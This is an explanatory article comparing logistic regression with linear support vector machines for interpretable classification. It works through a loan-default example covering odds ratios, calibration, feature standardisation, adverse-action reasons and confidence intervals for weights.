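# Why logistic regression is preferred when a classifier must be explained: its weights, its probabilities and their limits

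## What do logistic regression and a support vector machine compute?

Logistic regression and the support vector machine (SVM) are standard methods for building a binary classifier, a rule that sorts cases into two classes, such as spam and ordinary mail. Both learn the rule from examples whose class is already known. In their linear forms, both produce one number for each feature of a case, plus a constant. Even so, people who have to explain a classifier's decisions usually prefer logistic regression and call it more interpretable.

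Logistic regression is older than the support vector machine. *The early origins of the logit model* (2004) traces the logistic curve to the Belgian mathematician Verhulst, who probably invented it in 1838 to describe population growth and named it in 1845. According to *What's So Special About Logit?* (Allison, 2015), Joseph Berkson introduced the statistical model in 1944, and it became popular after David Cox's 1970 book on binary data, eventually dominating the analysis of such data in the social and biomedical sciences.

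*Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) introduced the usual form of the SVM by extending an earlier method to training data that no boundary separates perfectly. This version first maps the features into a much larger space with a non-linear function, after which there is generally no longer one weight for each original feature. The linear SVM uses the original features directly, so it is the fair comparison with logistic regression.

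### The score and the decision

A linear classifier multiplies each feature of a case by a weight (or coefficient), adds up the products and adds a constant. The result is the linear score,

z = w·x + b

where x stands for the features, w for the weights and b for the constant. Suppose a lender has fitted a logistic regression to past loans and obtained this model (the numbers are invented):

log-odds of default = −3.0 + 0.8 × (missed payments) + 0.4 × (debt-to-income ratio, in tens of percentage points) − 0.1 × (years with employer)

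Take an applicant with 2 missed payments, a debt-to-income ratio of 30% and 5 years with the same employer. The ratio enters as 3, because the model counts it in tens of points, and the score is

z = −3.0 + 1.6 + 1.2 − 0.5 = −0.7

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, p/(1 − p). UCLA's *How do I interpret odds ratios in logistic regression?* gives an example in which the probability of success is 0.8, so the probability of failure is 0.2 and the odds of success are 4. The log-odds, or logit, on the left of the model is the natural logarithm of the odds. It is zero when p is one half, negative below that and positive above, and it can take any value. Logistic regression equates the score with the log-odds rather than the probability because the score is a weighted sum, which can also take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between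 0 and 1.

Solving for p gives the sigmoid, or logistic function:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

For the applicant, the model estimates the odds of default at e^(−0.7), about 0.50, which gives a probability of 0.50/1.50, or about 0.33.

The simplest way to turn p into a yes-or-no answer is to predict default when p exceeds one half. That happens exactly when z exceeds zero, so the decision does not depend on the sigmoid. A linear SVM also predicts by the sign of its score. *LIBLINEAR* (Fan, Chang and colleagues, 2008), a paper on a software library that fits both kinds of model, therefore gives one decision function for both. Our applicant's score is −0.7, so the prediction is "will repay". Nobody could tell from the weights and the yes-or-no decisions alone which method had produced them.

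### Two ways to charge for a mistake

The two methods differ in how they choose the weights. Each looks for weights that make the total loss over the training examples small, where the loss measures how badly an example's score fits its known class. If the classes are coded as y = +1 (default) and y = −1 (repaid), the product yz is positive when the score z falls on the correct side of zero, and it grows as the score moves further into that side. This product is the margin of the example. Dividing it by the length of the weight vector, ‖w‖, gives a geometric distance from the decision boundary, which is also called the margin.

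Logistic regression uses log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the outcome that occurred. Jaakkola (2006), in *The Support Vector Machine and regularization*, a lecture for a machine learning course at MIT, derives it in three steps. The sigmoid is symmetric, so the probability of the observed class is the sigmoid of yz whichever class it was. If the examples are independent, the probability of all the observed labels together is the product of these terms. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, in which each example contributes

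log loss = ln(1 + e^(−yz))

Minimising log loss therefore means choosing the weights that make the training labels most probable. The loss for our applicant is −ln 0.33, about 1.1, if they default and −ln 0.67, about 0.4, if they repay.

The SVM uses hinge loss:

hinge loss = max(0, 1 − yz)

An SVM that gave the same applicant a score of −0.7 would have a loss of 1.7 if the applicant defaulted and 0.3 if they repaid. The loss for a repayment is above zero, even though the prediction is correct, because the margin of 0.7 is less than 1. The loss is zero only when the margin is at least 1.

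| Margin yz | Log loss | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.13 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0 |

The two columns fall together, and on many datasets the resulting classifiers have similar accuracy. The losses differ in the last two rows. Log loss never reaches zero, so every example keeps some influence on the weights. Jaakkola shows that when the weights are adjusted one example at a time, each example moves them in proportion to the probability the model gave to the wrong class. Hinge loss is zero from a margin of 1 upward, so an example beyond that point has no influence, and refitting the SVM without it would give the same boundary.

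The 1 in the hinge loss comes from geometry. Training data are linearly separable if some linear score puts every example on its correct side. Usually many boundaries separate such data, and Cortes and Vapnik choose the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. They fix the scale of the score by requiring a margin yz of at least 1 for every example. The width of the gap is then 2/‖w‖, so the smallest weights that meet the requirement give the widest gap. The examples with a margin of exactly 1 are the support vectors, and they alone determine the boundary. When the data are not separable, some examples must have margins below 1, and hinge loss measures the shortfall. Those examples are also support vectors.

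The SVM can also be derived from logistic regression. Swersky does this in *Support Vector Machines vs Logistic Regression*, a University of Toronto tutorial, by aiming only for correct decisions rather than accurate probabilities. For every training example, the odds in favour of the correct class must be at least some constant greater than 1, which means that yz must be at least the log of that constant. Setting the log to 1 and choosing the smallest weights that meet this requirement gives the maximum-margin SVM. The derivation does not settle whether the SVM's scores can still be read as log-odds.

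Small weights matter to logistic regression too. Jaakkola points out that on linearly separable data one can always lower the log loss by scaling up a set of weights that already separates the classes, so the best weights are infinite and the model predicts every training label with probability 1. The usual remedy is a penalty on the size of the weights. With it, as Fan and colleagues write, both methods solve a single problem:

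minimise ½‖w‖² + C × (sum of the losses)

Logistic regression and the SVM differ only in their loss. The constant C sets the balance between the loss and the penalty, and a large C means a weak penalty. The squared length ‖w‖² is the L2 penalty, which shrinks the weights but seldom makes any of them exactly zero. The L1 penalty uses the sum of the absolute values of the weights instead and sets many of them to zero, which leaves fewer features to examine. Fan and colleagues' library offers both penalties for both methods, though its L1-penalized SVM squares the hinge loss.

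### What it means for a probability to be right

The lender's model gave our applicant a 0.33 chance of default. The applicant will either default or not, and neither outcome can confirm or refute that number, but we can check a group of forecasts. A classifier is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives probability p, a fraction p turn out positive. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, gives a simple example in which ten cases all get a probability of 0.7 and seven turn out as predicted.

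The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts into ten bins by stated probability and shows how often it rained in each bin. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53% of the time, so those forecasts were a little low. A reliability diagram plots such a table, with predicted probability on one axis and observed frequency on the other. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal.

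Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number. In each bin, take the absolute difference between the average predicted probability and the observed fraction of positives. Then average these gaps over the bins, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |observed fraction − average prediction|

Silva Filho and colleagues calculate an expected calibration error of about 0.19 for a toy set of 30 cases in five bins. Most of the error comes from one bin of seven cases, where the average prediction was 0.77 but only two cases were positive.

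ECE is handy, but Silva Filho and colleagues warn that its value can change a lot with the number of bins. They also warn that a useless classifier can score a perfect zero by giving every case the overall rate of positives. If 10% of all loans default, a model that predicts 0.10 for every borrower is calibrated but doesn't distinguish between them. Lane counts 82 calibration measures, and dissatisfaction with the available ones may be part of why there are so many.

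Calibrated probabilities let people set the decision threshold from costs. Silva Filho and colleagues give the best threshold as the cost of a false positive divided by the combined cost of a false positive and a false negative. If lending to someone who defaults costs the lender four times as much as turning away someone who would have repaid, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. The lender therefore refuses our applicant at 0.33, although the one-half rule would have approved the loan. If the 0.33 is poorly calibrated, the refusal may be a mistake.

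### Two claims, not one

The preference for logistic regression rests on two claims that people tend to run together.

The weights w_j are said to show how important each feature is, or at least how it affects the prediction. This is a large part of why *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) describes logistic regression as a prototypical interpretable classifier, a reputation the paper then disputes.

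Logistic regression is said to output probabilities that can be taken at face value, so that 0.33 means one in three. Swersky writes without qualification that it "gives calibrated probabilities that can be interpreted as confidence in a decision." An older version of the scikit-learn manual said that logistic regression returns well-calibrated predictions "by default", but the current text of scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* says only that it is "more likely" to.

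Many authors give both reasons together, as Verma (2026) does in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* when choosing logistic regression to audit a fake-news dataset. But one can hold without the other. Doubling every number in the loan model, including the constant, leaves the ranking of the features by weight unchanged. Every score also keeps its sign, so every decision at the one-half threshold stays the same. However, the applicant's score moves from −0.7 to −1.4 and the probability of default drops from 0.33 to just under 0.20, so the lender with the 0.2 threshold now approves the loan. At most one of the two models can be calibrated for applicants like this one, and the ranking of the weights doesn't show which.

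In the FAQ for LIBLINEAR, Fan and colleagues' library, the maintainers generally recommend the linear SVM because it trains faster and its accuracy is competitive. They suggest logistic regression to users who want probabilities, and recommend the L1 penalty, which works with either method, to users who want to identify important features. On that advice, only the need for probabilities is a reason to choose logistic regression over an SVM.

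In the 2006 lecture, Jaakkola showed that log loss gives each prediction a clear probabilistic meaning, then warned students that this does not make the values sensible or calibrated. According to the lecture notes, probability estimates are rarely well calibrated but can still be useful.

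## What does a logistic regression weight say?

In the loan model, missed payments have a weight of 0.8. The score is the log-odds of default, so one more missed payment adds 0.8 to the log-odds, whatever the values of the other features. Few people think in log-odds, and the usual next step is to undo the logarithm. The odds are e^z, and raising feature j by one unit while the others stay fixed turns z into z + w_j. The new odds divided by the old odds are then

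e^(z + w_j) / e^z = e^(w_j)

This is the odds ratio. For missed payments it is e^0.8, or 2.23. With a third missed payment, our applicant's odds of default rise from 0.50 to 1.11, and the probability from 0.33 to 0.52. Odds ratios multiply, so two more missed payments would multiply the odds by 2.23 × 2.23, or about 4.95. Ten more percentage points of debt multiply the odds by 1.49, and another year with the employer multiplies them by 0.90.

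The third missed payment multiplies the odds of default by 2.23, but it makes default only about 1.6 times as likely, because the probability rises from 0.33 to 0.52. Norton, Dowd and Maciejewski warn in *Odds Ratios* (2018), a guide for readers of the medical journal *JAMA*, that people often mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of probabilities. They point out that an odds ratio of 2.0 fits probabilities of 1% and 0.5%, of 50% and 33%, or of 80% and 67%, but only in the first pair is one probability double the other. In a study they discuss, 50.8% of male physicians and 42.6% of female physicians received payments from industry, which gives an odds ratio of 1.39 but a probability ratio of 1.19. The two ratios are nearly equal for rare outcomes, and the difference starts to matter when the outcome occurs in more than about 10% of cases.

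### From odds to probabilities

The slope of the sigmoid gives the effect of a weight on the probability itself. Differentiating p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) gives dp/dz = p(1 − p). Each unit of feature j changes z by w_j, so

marginal effect of feature j = p(1 − p)w_j

The factor p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25, when p is one half. A weight divided by four is therefore the most that one unit of a feature can move the probability, which for missed payments is 0.20. Near 0 or 1 the factor almost vanishes, and the same weight hardly moves the prediction at all. One more missed payment has these effects on borrowers who start from different probabilities:

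| Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | +0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| 0.33 | 0.52 | +0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | +0.19 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| 0.98 | 0.99 | +0.01 |

The lender can publish one odds ratio for missed payments, but not one change in probability. Dervovic and colleagues point out that users with different risk scores therefore can't apply the same weight in the same way. A positive weight still means that increasing the feature raises the probability, whatever the starting point. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) describes this as the most fundamental reading of a logistic model.

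To summarize a feature's effect on the predicted probability in a single number, one can compute p(1 − p)w_j for every case in the data and take the mean. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) offers this average marginal effect to the many practitioners who find logistic weights hard to interpret. For a yes-or-no feature, one predicts each case's probability with the feature set to 1 and then to 0, and averages the differences.

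The average marginal effect also avoids a problem with odds ratios, which can change when a model leaves out a variable, even one unrelated to the predictor being studied. Suppose two equally large groups of borrowers have a 0.10 and a 0.90 chance of default, and missed payments are equally common in both. In each group, one more missed payment multiplies the odds of default by 2.23. A model that leaves out the group fits the average of the two groups' probabilities, which rises from 0.50 to about 0.575, so its odds ratio is about 1.35. Neither odds ratio is wrong, but the average change in probability is about 0.075 whether or not the model includes the group.

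Norton and colleagues explain that adding independent features that help predict the outcome generally increases the odds ratios of the features already in the model. They conclude that researchers should not compare odds ratios across models with different features or across studies with different samples. In *Log Odds and the Interpretation of Logit Models*, Norton and Dowd (2018) generally prefer average marginal effects to odds ratios, except in case–control studies. Researchers in those studies choose how many positives to include, so the predicted probabilities mean little outside the study.

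### Which feature matters most?

Missed payments have the largest raw weight (0.8), followed by the debt ratio (0.4) and years with the employer (0.1, ignoring the sign). This order depends on the units. If the lender had entered the debt ratio in single percentage points, its weight would have been 0.04 and every prediction would have stayed the same. Gelman (2007) gives a more extreme example in *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations*, a regression of the logarithm of men's earnings on height. The slope is 0.024 with height in inches, 0.00096 in millimetres and 1,549 in miles.

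To compare the weights of features measured in different units, analysts usually multiply each weight by its feature's standard deviation. The result is the change in log-odds for a typical difference between borrowers in that feature, rather than for a one-unit difference.

| Feature | Weight | Standard deviation | Standardised weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Debt ratio (tens of points) | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
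| Years with employer | −0.1 | 7 | −0.70 |

The order is now reversed because borrowers differ by many years of employment but seldom by more than one or two missed payments. Employment therefore affects predictions more across the dataset, even though its weight per year is small.

If the fit includes a penalty, the features must be standardised first. A feature in large units needs a large weight, so its penalty is larger only because of its units. Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008), in *A Weakly Informative Default Prior Distribution for Logistic and Other Regression Models*, therefore rescale every non-binary feature before they place priors on the weights. These priors pull the weights towards zero much as a penalty does.

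Standardising works badly for yes-or-no features. In the course handout *Standardized Coefficients in Logistic Regression*, Williams (2024) objects that a one-standard-deviation increase in a variable like gender makes no sense. A feature that equals 1 for half of the cases has a standard deviation of 0.5, so standardising halves its weight, although the feature can only change between 0 and 1. Gelman's 2007 solution is to divide numeric features by two standard deviations and leave yes-or-no features unchanged. The three loan weights then become 1.12, 1.20 and −1.40, and can be compared with the raw weight of a yes-or-no feature. In Gelman's logistic regression for rodents in New York City apartments, for example, the number of physical defects had a raw weight of 0.49, close to the 0.51 for the indicator of Hispanic residents. After rescaling, the weight for defects was 1.47, while the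 indicator's was still 0.51.

Skewed features are harder to rescale, and Gelman admits that neither automatic method solves everything. If only 10% of cases have a 1, two standard deviations come to 0.6, so the raw weight, which describes a change from 0 to 1, covers a bigger jump than the rescaled weights next to it. Counts can be skewed too. Most borrowers have missed no payments, so the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation only 0.7, which puts our applicant's two missed payments 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. For skewed amounts such as income, analysts often take the logarithm, and the weight then describes the effect of multiplying the income by a fixed factor. Any rescaling should come after the logarithm.

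Standardised weights also depend on who is in the data. A lender with young customers, whose years with an employer vary by 3 instead of 7, would get −0.30 from the same model and rank employment last. Statisticians also disagree on how to standardise. *Six Approaches to Calculating Standardized Logistic Regression Coefficients* (2004) finds that the least attractive method is to divide the weight by its standard error, which was the method software then offered most readily. The result measures how confident one can be that the weight isn't zero. It grows with the number of cases, so a trivial effect can score highly in a big enough dataset.

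### Splitting one prediction

A refused applicant has little use for a ranking across all borrowers. They want to know what happened in their own case. Because the score is a sum, it splits exactly into one part for each feature:

contribution of feature j = w_j(x_j − mean_j)

Suppose that borrowers have on average 0.3 missed payments, a debt ratio of 25% and 8 years with their employer. A borrower with exactly these values has a score of −2.56, or a 7% chance of default. Our applicant differs from that borrower by

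- missed payments: 0.8 × (2 − 0.3) = 1.36
- debt ratio: 0.4 × (3 − 2.5) = 0.20
- years with employer: −0.1 × (5 − 8) = 0.30

and −2.56 + 1.36 + 0.20 + 0.30 gives back the score of −0.70. Missed payments account for nearly three quarters of the gap even though they have the smallest standardised weight.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a method that works for any model, gives these same contributions when the model is linear. It splits a model's output among its features by averaging the difference each feature makes over all the orders in which the features could be added. That can take a great deal of computation, but in a linear score the order makes no difference. *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation* (Nohara, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2021) gives the SHAP value in this case as w_j(x_j − mean_j). It defines a feature's importance as the variance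 of its contributions, which for logistic regression is the square of the standardised weight. The ranking of features for the whole dataset is therefore calculated from the same contributions that split one person's score.

The split is exact only in log-odds. Subtracting the 1.36 for missed payments from our applicant's log-odds lowers the probability of default from 0.33 to 0.11, a drop of 0.22. Adding the same 1.36 to the average borrower's log-odds raises the probability from 0.07 to 0.23, a rise of 0.16. Anyone telling the applicant how many percentage points the missed payments added has to choose between answers like these.

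### Reasons for refusal

This arithmetic has legal consequences in credit decisions, because a lender in the United States who turns down an application must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, written at the bank Wells Fargo, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) compare the refused applicant with a reference applicant whom the model would accept. In a linear model, each feature's share of the refusal is its weight times the difference between the two applicants' values for that feature. This is the formula above with the reference applicant in place of the mean, and it is this simple only when the model has no interactions. If the model also contains the product of two features, that term belongs to both, and Nair and colleagues split it between them by averaging over the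 two orders in which the features could change.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the US rule, allows more than one way to choose the reasons. A lender may choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. The reasons must be factors that the system scored, and listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how a factor counted, so a notice may give "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

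The main reason for a refusal can depend on whom we compare the applicant with, even if the applicant and the model stay the same. With a threshold of 0.2, the lender refuses our applicant. When we compare the applicant with the average borrower, the main reason is missed payments. Suppose that the applicants who only just passed have on average 1.9 missed payments, a debt ratio of 22% and 7.9 years with their employer. When we compare our applicant with them instead, the shares are 0.08 for missed payments, 0.32 for the debt ratio and 0.29 for employment, so the main reason is the debt ratio, and missed payments matter least.

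*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) reports the same kind of switch in a simulation with a more complex model. One applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. Delinquency was the top reason when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, but revolving credit was the top reason when the comparison was with those who had a more similar payment history. Even in a model as simple as the lender's, the weights alone don't determine the reasons an applicant receives.

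### Scorecards and weight of evidence

Many lenders present a logistic regression as a scorecard, a table of points that can be added up by hand. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026) includes part of one. A borrower who has never been 30 to 59 days late gets 8 points, one who has been late once gets −13, and one who has been late twice or more gets −29. Monthly income matters much less, with −4 points for the lowest bracket and 5 for the highest. The first late payment lowers the score by 21 points and the second by another 16, a difference that a single weight on the number of late payments could not capture.

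To get there, the lender cuts each feature into bins and replaces each bin with its weight of evidence. The idea is older than credit scoring. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, trace it to Peirce in 1878 and credit Good with making it popular. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a hypothesis after seeing some evidence are the log-odds before it plus the weight of evidence. In their example, if a fever doubles the odds that a patient has flu, it has a weight of evidence of ln 2, however common flu is. For a bin of a credit feature,

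weight of evidence = ln(share of all defaulters in the bin / share of all repayers in the bin)

If 30% of defaulters and 5% of repayers have missed two or more payments, the weight of evidence for that bin is ln(30/5), or 1.79. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) divides the repayers' share by the defaulters' share instead, which flips the sign and gives −1.79.

The lender then fits a logistic regression to these values. With one feature, the fitted weight is exactly 1 and the constant is the log-odds of default in the whole dataset, just as in Bayes' rule. With several features, the evidence overlaps, and the weights are usually below 1 so that the model doesn't count it twice. If missed payments get a weight of 0.7, our applicant's bin adds 0.7 × 1.79, or 1.25, to the log-odds. Finally, the lender converts log-odds to points. If 20 points represent a doubling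 of the odds, the lender multiplies by 20/ln 2, and the applicant loses 36 points.

*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) describes this encoding as valuable because it preserves the feature-by-feature breakdown that regulators want to audit. But each bin has the same value for every applicant. Sudjianto and Burakov object that using 85% of a credit line gets the same weight of evidence whether the applicant has a clean fifteen-year record or a two-year record with recent late payments. They propose instead to measure how much a feature adds once the rest of that applicant's record is known. If the feature raises the estimated risk from 10% to 20%, the odds grow by a factor of 2.25 and the conditional weight of evidence is ln 2.25, or 0.81.

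### How precise is a weight?

All these readings treat the weight as a known number, but it is an estimate from a sample. Logistic regression comes with a standard way to measure the uncertainty, because minimising its log loss maximises the likelihood, the probability of the training labels. If the log loss climbs steeply as one moves a weight away from its best value, the data pin that weight down. If it stays nearly flat, many other values would fit about as well. The curvature at the minimum is the matrix

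Σ p_i(1 − p_i) x_i x_iᵀ

where the sum runs over the training cases and each x_i includes a 1 for the constant. The diagonal of the inverse matrix holds the approximate variances of the weights, and their square roots are the standard errors. A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the weight to 1.96 above it. Taking the exponential of both ends gives the interval for the odds ratio.

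In small samples these intervals can be very wide. Williams fits a model to predict which of 32 students got an A. Grade point average has a weight of 2.83, which is an odds ratio of 16.9. But the standard error is 1.26, so the interval runs from 0.35 to 5.30 for the weight and from 1.4 to about 200 for the odds ratio. A test score has a weight of 0.095 with an interval from −0.18 to 0.37, so these data don't show whether a higher score raises or lowers the odds of an A.

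The formula assumes that someone chose the features in advance and fitted the model without a penalty. An L1 penalty violates both assumptions. It shrinks the remaining weights, so their exponentials understate the odds ratios. Worse, it selects the features using the same data that fit the weights. Poretschkin and Naeven class ordinary logistic regression as a method in which data only set the numbers in a fixed formula, and L1 as one in which data also select the formula. Some features are selected partly because chance made them look strong in this sample. Refitting without the penalty removes the shrinkage but ignores the selection, so the resulting intervals tend to be too narrow. A simple remedy is to select the features on one half of the data and compute the weights and intervals on the other half. A weight of zero doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant, since the penalty may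 have dropped it in favor of another feature that closely tracks it.

### More than two classes

Suppose the lender wants to predict whether a borrower will repay on time, repay late or default. Logistic regression then needs a set of weights for each class except one, the baseline. Here the baseline is repayment on time, and its score is fixed at 0. The probability of each class is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of these terms over all classes. If missed payments have a weight of 0.8 for default and 0.5 for late repayment, one more missed payment multiplies the odds of default against on-time repayment by e^0.8, or 2.23. It multiplies the odds of default against late repayment by e^(0.8 − 0.5), or 1.35.

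With three classes, even the sign of a weight doesn't reliably show whether a feature raises or lowers the probability of a class. For a borrower with a score of 1 for late repayment and 2 for default, one more missed payment lowers the probability of late repayment from 0.24 to 0.20, even though its weight for late repayment is positive, because it raises the score for default more.

If the classes have a natural order, a simpler model needs only one weight per feature. *A brief introduction on latent variable based ordinal regression models* (2023) explains that the exponential of this weight is a cumulative odds ratio, which compares the classes up to some level with those above it and is the same at every level. But it recommends looking at the predicted probabilities rather than relying on the weights. With very many unordered classes, a full list of contrasts is useless. Alvarez-Melis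 and colleagues suggest narrowing down the classes in steps, for instance by explaining first why a disease is viral rather than bacterial, and then which virus it is.

### Coefficients in health research

Medicine relies on logistic regression as heavily as lending does, and two reviews from 2026 give some idea of how medical researchers read the weights. Dong, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction*, examined 190 machine learning studies found in a search that ended in June 2023. Only 56 used any method of explanation. Of these, 26 used SHAP and 10 read importance from coefficients. Dong and colleagues call logistic regression inherently interpretable and infer importance from its coefficients or odds ratios, but they consider confidence intervals and p-values essential, since an impressive estimate may have a very wide interval.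 This is good advice about precision, but it doesn't solve the problem of units, because measuring age in decades instead of years greatly changes the odds ratio and leaves the p-value the same.

In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, a primer for clinical researchers, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) standardise the input features and describe the resulting coefficients as a straightforward measure of importance. They fit a logistic regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to about 1,200 heart disease records. In both models, the slope of the ST segment in an electrocardiogram and the type of chest pain rank among the most important features. They caution that such rankings describe associations rather than causes.

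Chest pain comes in four types, so the logistic regression has several weights for it. The primer combines them into one bar, whose length is the square root of the sum of their squares. The bar has no sign, and with the usual coding its length depends on which type of pain is the baseline. The primer also says that standardised coefficients can be interpreted as odds ratios. Exponentiating a single coefficient does give the odds ratio for a change of one standard deviation, but the combined bar can't be converted into an odds ratio.

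## Are the weights of a linear SVM harder to read?

A linear SVM trained on the lender's loans would also give one weight each to missed payments, the debt ratio and years with the employer. For more than twenty years, researchers have read such weights as measures of importance, and a popular method for choosing features depends on them.

### Ranking genes

Guyon, Weston and colleagues (2002), in *Gene Selection for Cancer Classification using Support Vector Machines*, looked for small sets of genes that could tell tissue samples apart. An SVM that separates its training data minimises ½‖w‖², and setting one weight w_j to zero changes this quantity by ½w_j². They therefore take the gene with the smallest squared weight to be the cheapest to remove. That holds for one gene at a time, so their method, recursive feature elimination, retrains the SVM after every removal:

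1. Train a linear SVM on the remaining genes.
2. Square each weight.
3. Remove the gene with the smallest square and start again.

The genes need standardising first, for the same reasons as in logistic regression. Retraining helps when genes duplicate one another. Suppose a dataset has two copies of one useful gene and three copies of another. The SVM might give the first two copies a weight of 1/4 each and the other three 1/6 each, so a single ranking would put the same gene in the top two places. If the method removes one copy at a time and retrains after each removal, the removed copy's weight shifts to the remaining copies of that gene, and the last two left are one copy of each gene.

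On a leukaemia dataset with 7,129 genes, 38 training samples and 34 test samples, an SVM with 8 or 16 genes chosen in this way made no test errors, compared with five when it used all the genes. An older method, which scores each gene separately, needed 64 genes to reach one error. On 62 colon samples, Guyon and colleagues report 98% accuracy with four genes, against 86% for the older method.

The accuracy that Guyon and colleagues reported for the colon data is too high, because they chose the genes using all 62 samples and only then held samples out one by one to measure accuracy. Every held-out sample had already influenced the choice of genes. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, kept the test samples out of gene selection as well as training. Over 50 random splits of the colon data, the test error was above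 15% for every number of genes. It stayed roughly level until about 64 of the 2,000 genes remained, and then it rose. The SVM weights were therefore good enough to discard almost 97% of the genes with little increase in error, but discarding them did not make the classifier much better.

Zhu and Hastie (2004), in *Classification of gene microarrays by penalized logistic regression*, ran recursive feature elimination with both methods on three cancer datasets. The test errors were identical:

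| Dataset | Test errors, either method | Genes kept, logistic regression | Genes kept, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia, 2 types | 1 of 34 | 26 | 31 |
| Childhood tumours, 4 types | 0 of 20 | 8 | 32 |
| Common cancers, 14 types | 9 of 54 | 294 | 315 |

Zhu and Hastie think logistic regression kept fewer genes because its penalty always shrinks the weights, whereas a weak penalty hardly affects the SVM on separable data. But when there were more than two classes, they removed the smallest weights overall for logistic regression and the smallest within each class for the SVM. That difference in method may partly explain the gap between 8 and 32 genes.

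### Rules for choosing a word

Spanish uses *pared* for an indoor wall and *muro* for an outdoor one. In *When is Wall a Pared and when a Muro?*, Chaudhary, Yin and colleagues (2021) wanted to automatically extract rules for choosing between such words and teach them to English speakers. They used a linear SVM because its weights "can be easily interpreted as the importance of each feature", which is what people usually say about logistic regression.

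For each ambiguous English word, they trained one SVM per translation on features of the surrounding sentence, such as nearby words, their senses and pairs of words. The 20 features with the largest weights became the rules for that translation. For example, "stone" near "wall" suggests the translation *muro*. Features like these are normally coded as present or absent, so their weights share a unit and make more sense to rank than the weights of payments and years.

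The SVM chose the right Spanish word 66.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% for always choosing the most common translation, 62.4% for a decision tree and 70.7% for the neural network BERT. Seven people then practised Spanish words and nine practised Greek ones, with the rules for some words and without them for others. With the rules they reached 81% accuracy after about 20 questions, and without them they needed more than 40. The rules helped most for words on which the SVM was accurate. The study shows that people can learn from SVM weights once someone has turned them into sentences. Chaudhary and colleagues did not try logistic regression, so we don't know whether rules based on its weights would have been better.

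### The unit of an SVM weight

Suppose every number in the lender's linear SVM were exactly half the corresponding number in the logistic model, so that missed payments had a weight of 0.4. The yes-or-no decisions and the ranking of the features would stay the same, as they would if the numbers were doubled. Each feature would also account for the same share of the gap between our applicant and the average borrower, so a refusal letter based on that comparison could list the same reasons in the same order.

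The weights of a linear SVM do not give odds ratios. An SVM score of 1 is the point at which the hinge loss of a positive example reaches zero, so a weight of 0.4 means that one more missed payment raises a borrower's score by four tenths of the distance from the boundary to that point. The exponential of 0.4 is 1.49, but the odds of default do not necessarily change by that factor. In the logistic model, the factor was 2.23. Platt scaling can estimate the conversion from SVM scores to odds by fitting a one-variable logistic regression to the scores.

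A real SVM would not give exactly half of each logistic weight, because the two losses fit the data differently. Chang, Park and Yan (2026), in *Using SVM to Estimate and Predict Binary Choice Models*, give a condition under which an SVM still recovers the ratios between the true weights in large samples. They assume that an outcome is positive when a weighted sum of the features plus random noise exceeds a threshold, as in logistic regression. The condition is that the average of each feature changes linearly with that weighted sum. The SVM must also reweight the classes when one is much rarer. The ratios are enough to rank the features, but they don't give the weights' units. Normally distributed features meet the condition, but the counts and yes-or-no features that fill most credit files generally don't.

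### Intervals without a likelihood

The standard errors of logistic regression come from the curvature of the log loss. Hinge loss is a straight line below a margin of 1 and flat above it, with a kink at 1, so it has no curvature to use. It is also not the negative logarithm of a probability that the SVM assigns to the labels, so there is no likelihood from which to calculate standard errors.

Intervals are still possible. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *A Bahadur Representation of the Linear Support Vector Machine*, proved that under suitable conditions the weights of a linear SVM are approximately normally distributed in large samples. *Distributed Inference for Linear Support Vector Machine* (2018) builds confidence intervals from a variance of the form

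D⁻¹ G D⁻¹

where G measures how much the slope of the loss varies from case to case and D is the curvature of the average loss over the whole population. Averaging smooths out the kinks, and D then depends on how many cases lie near a margin of 1. Statisticians call this a sandwich. In a correctly specified logistic regression D and G are equal, so the sandwich reduces to the familiar inverse of the curvature.

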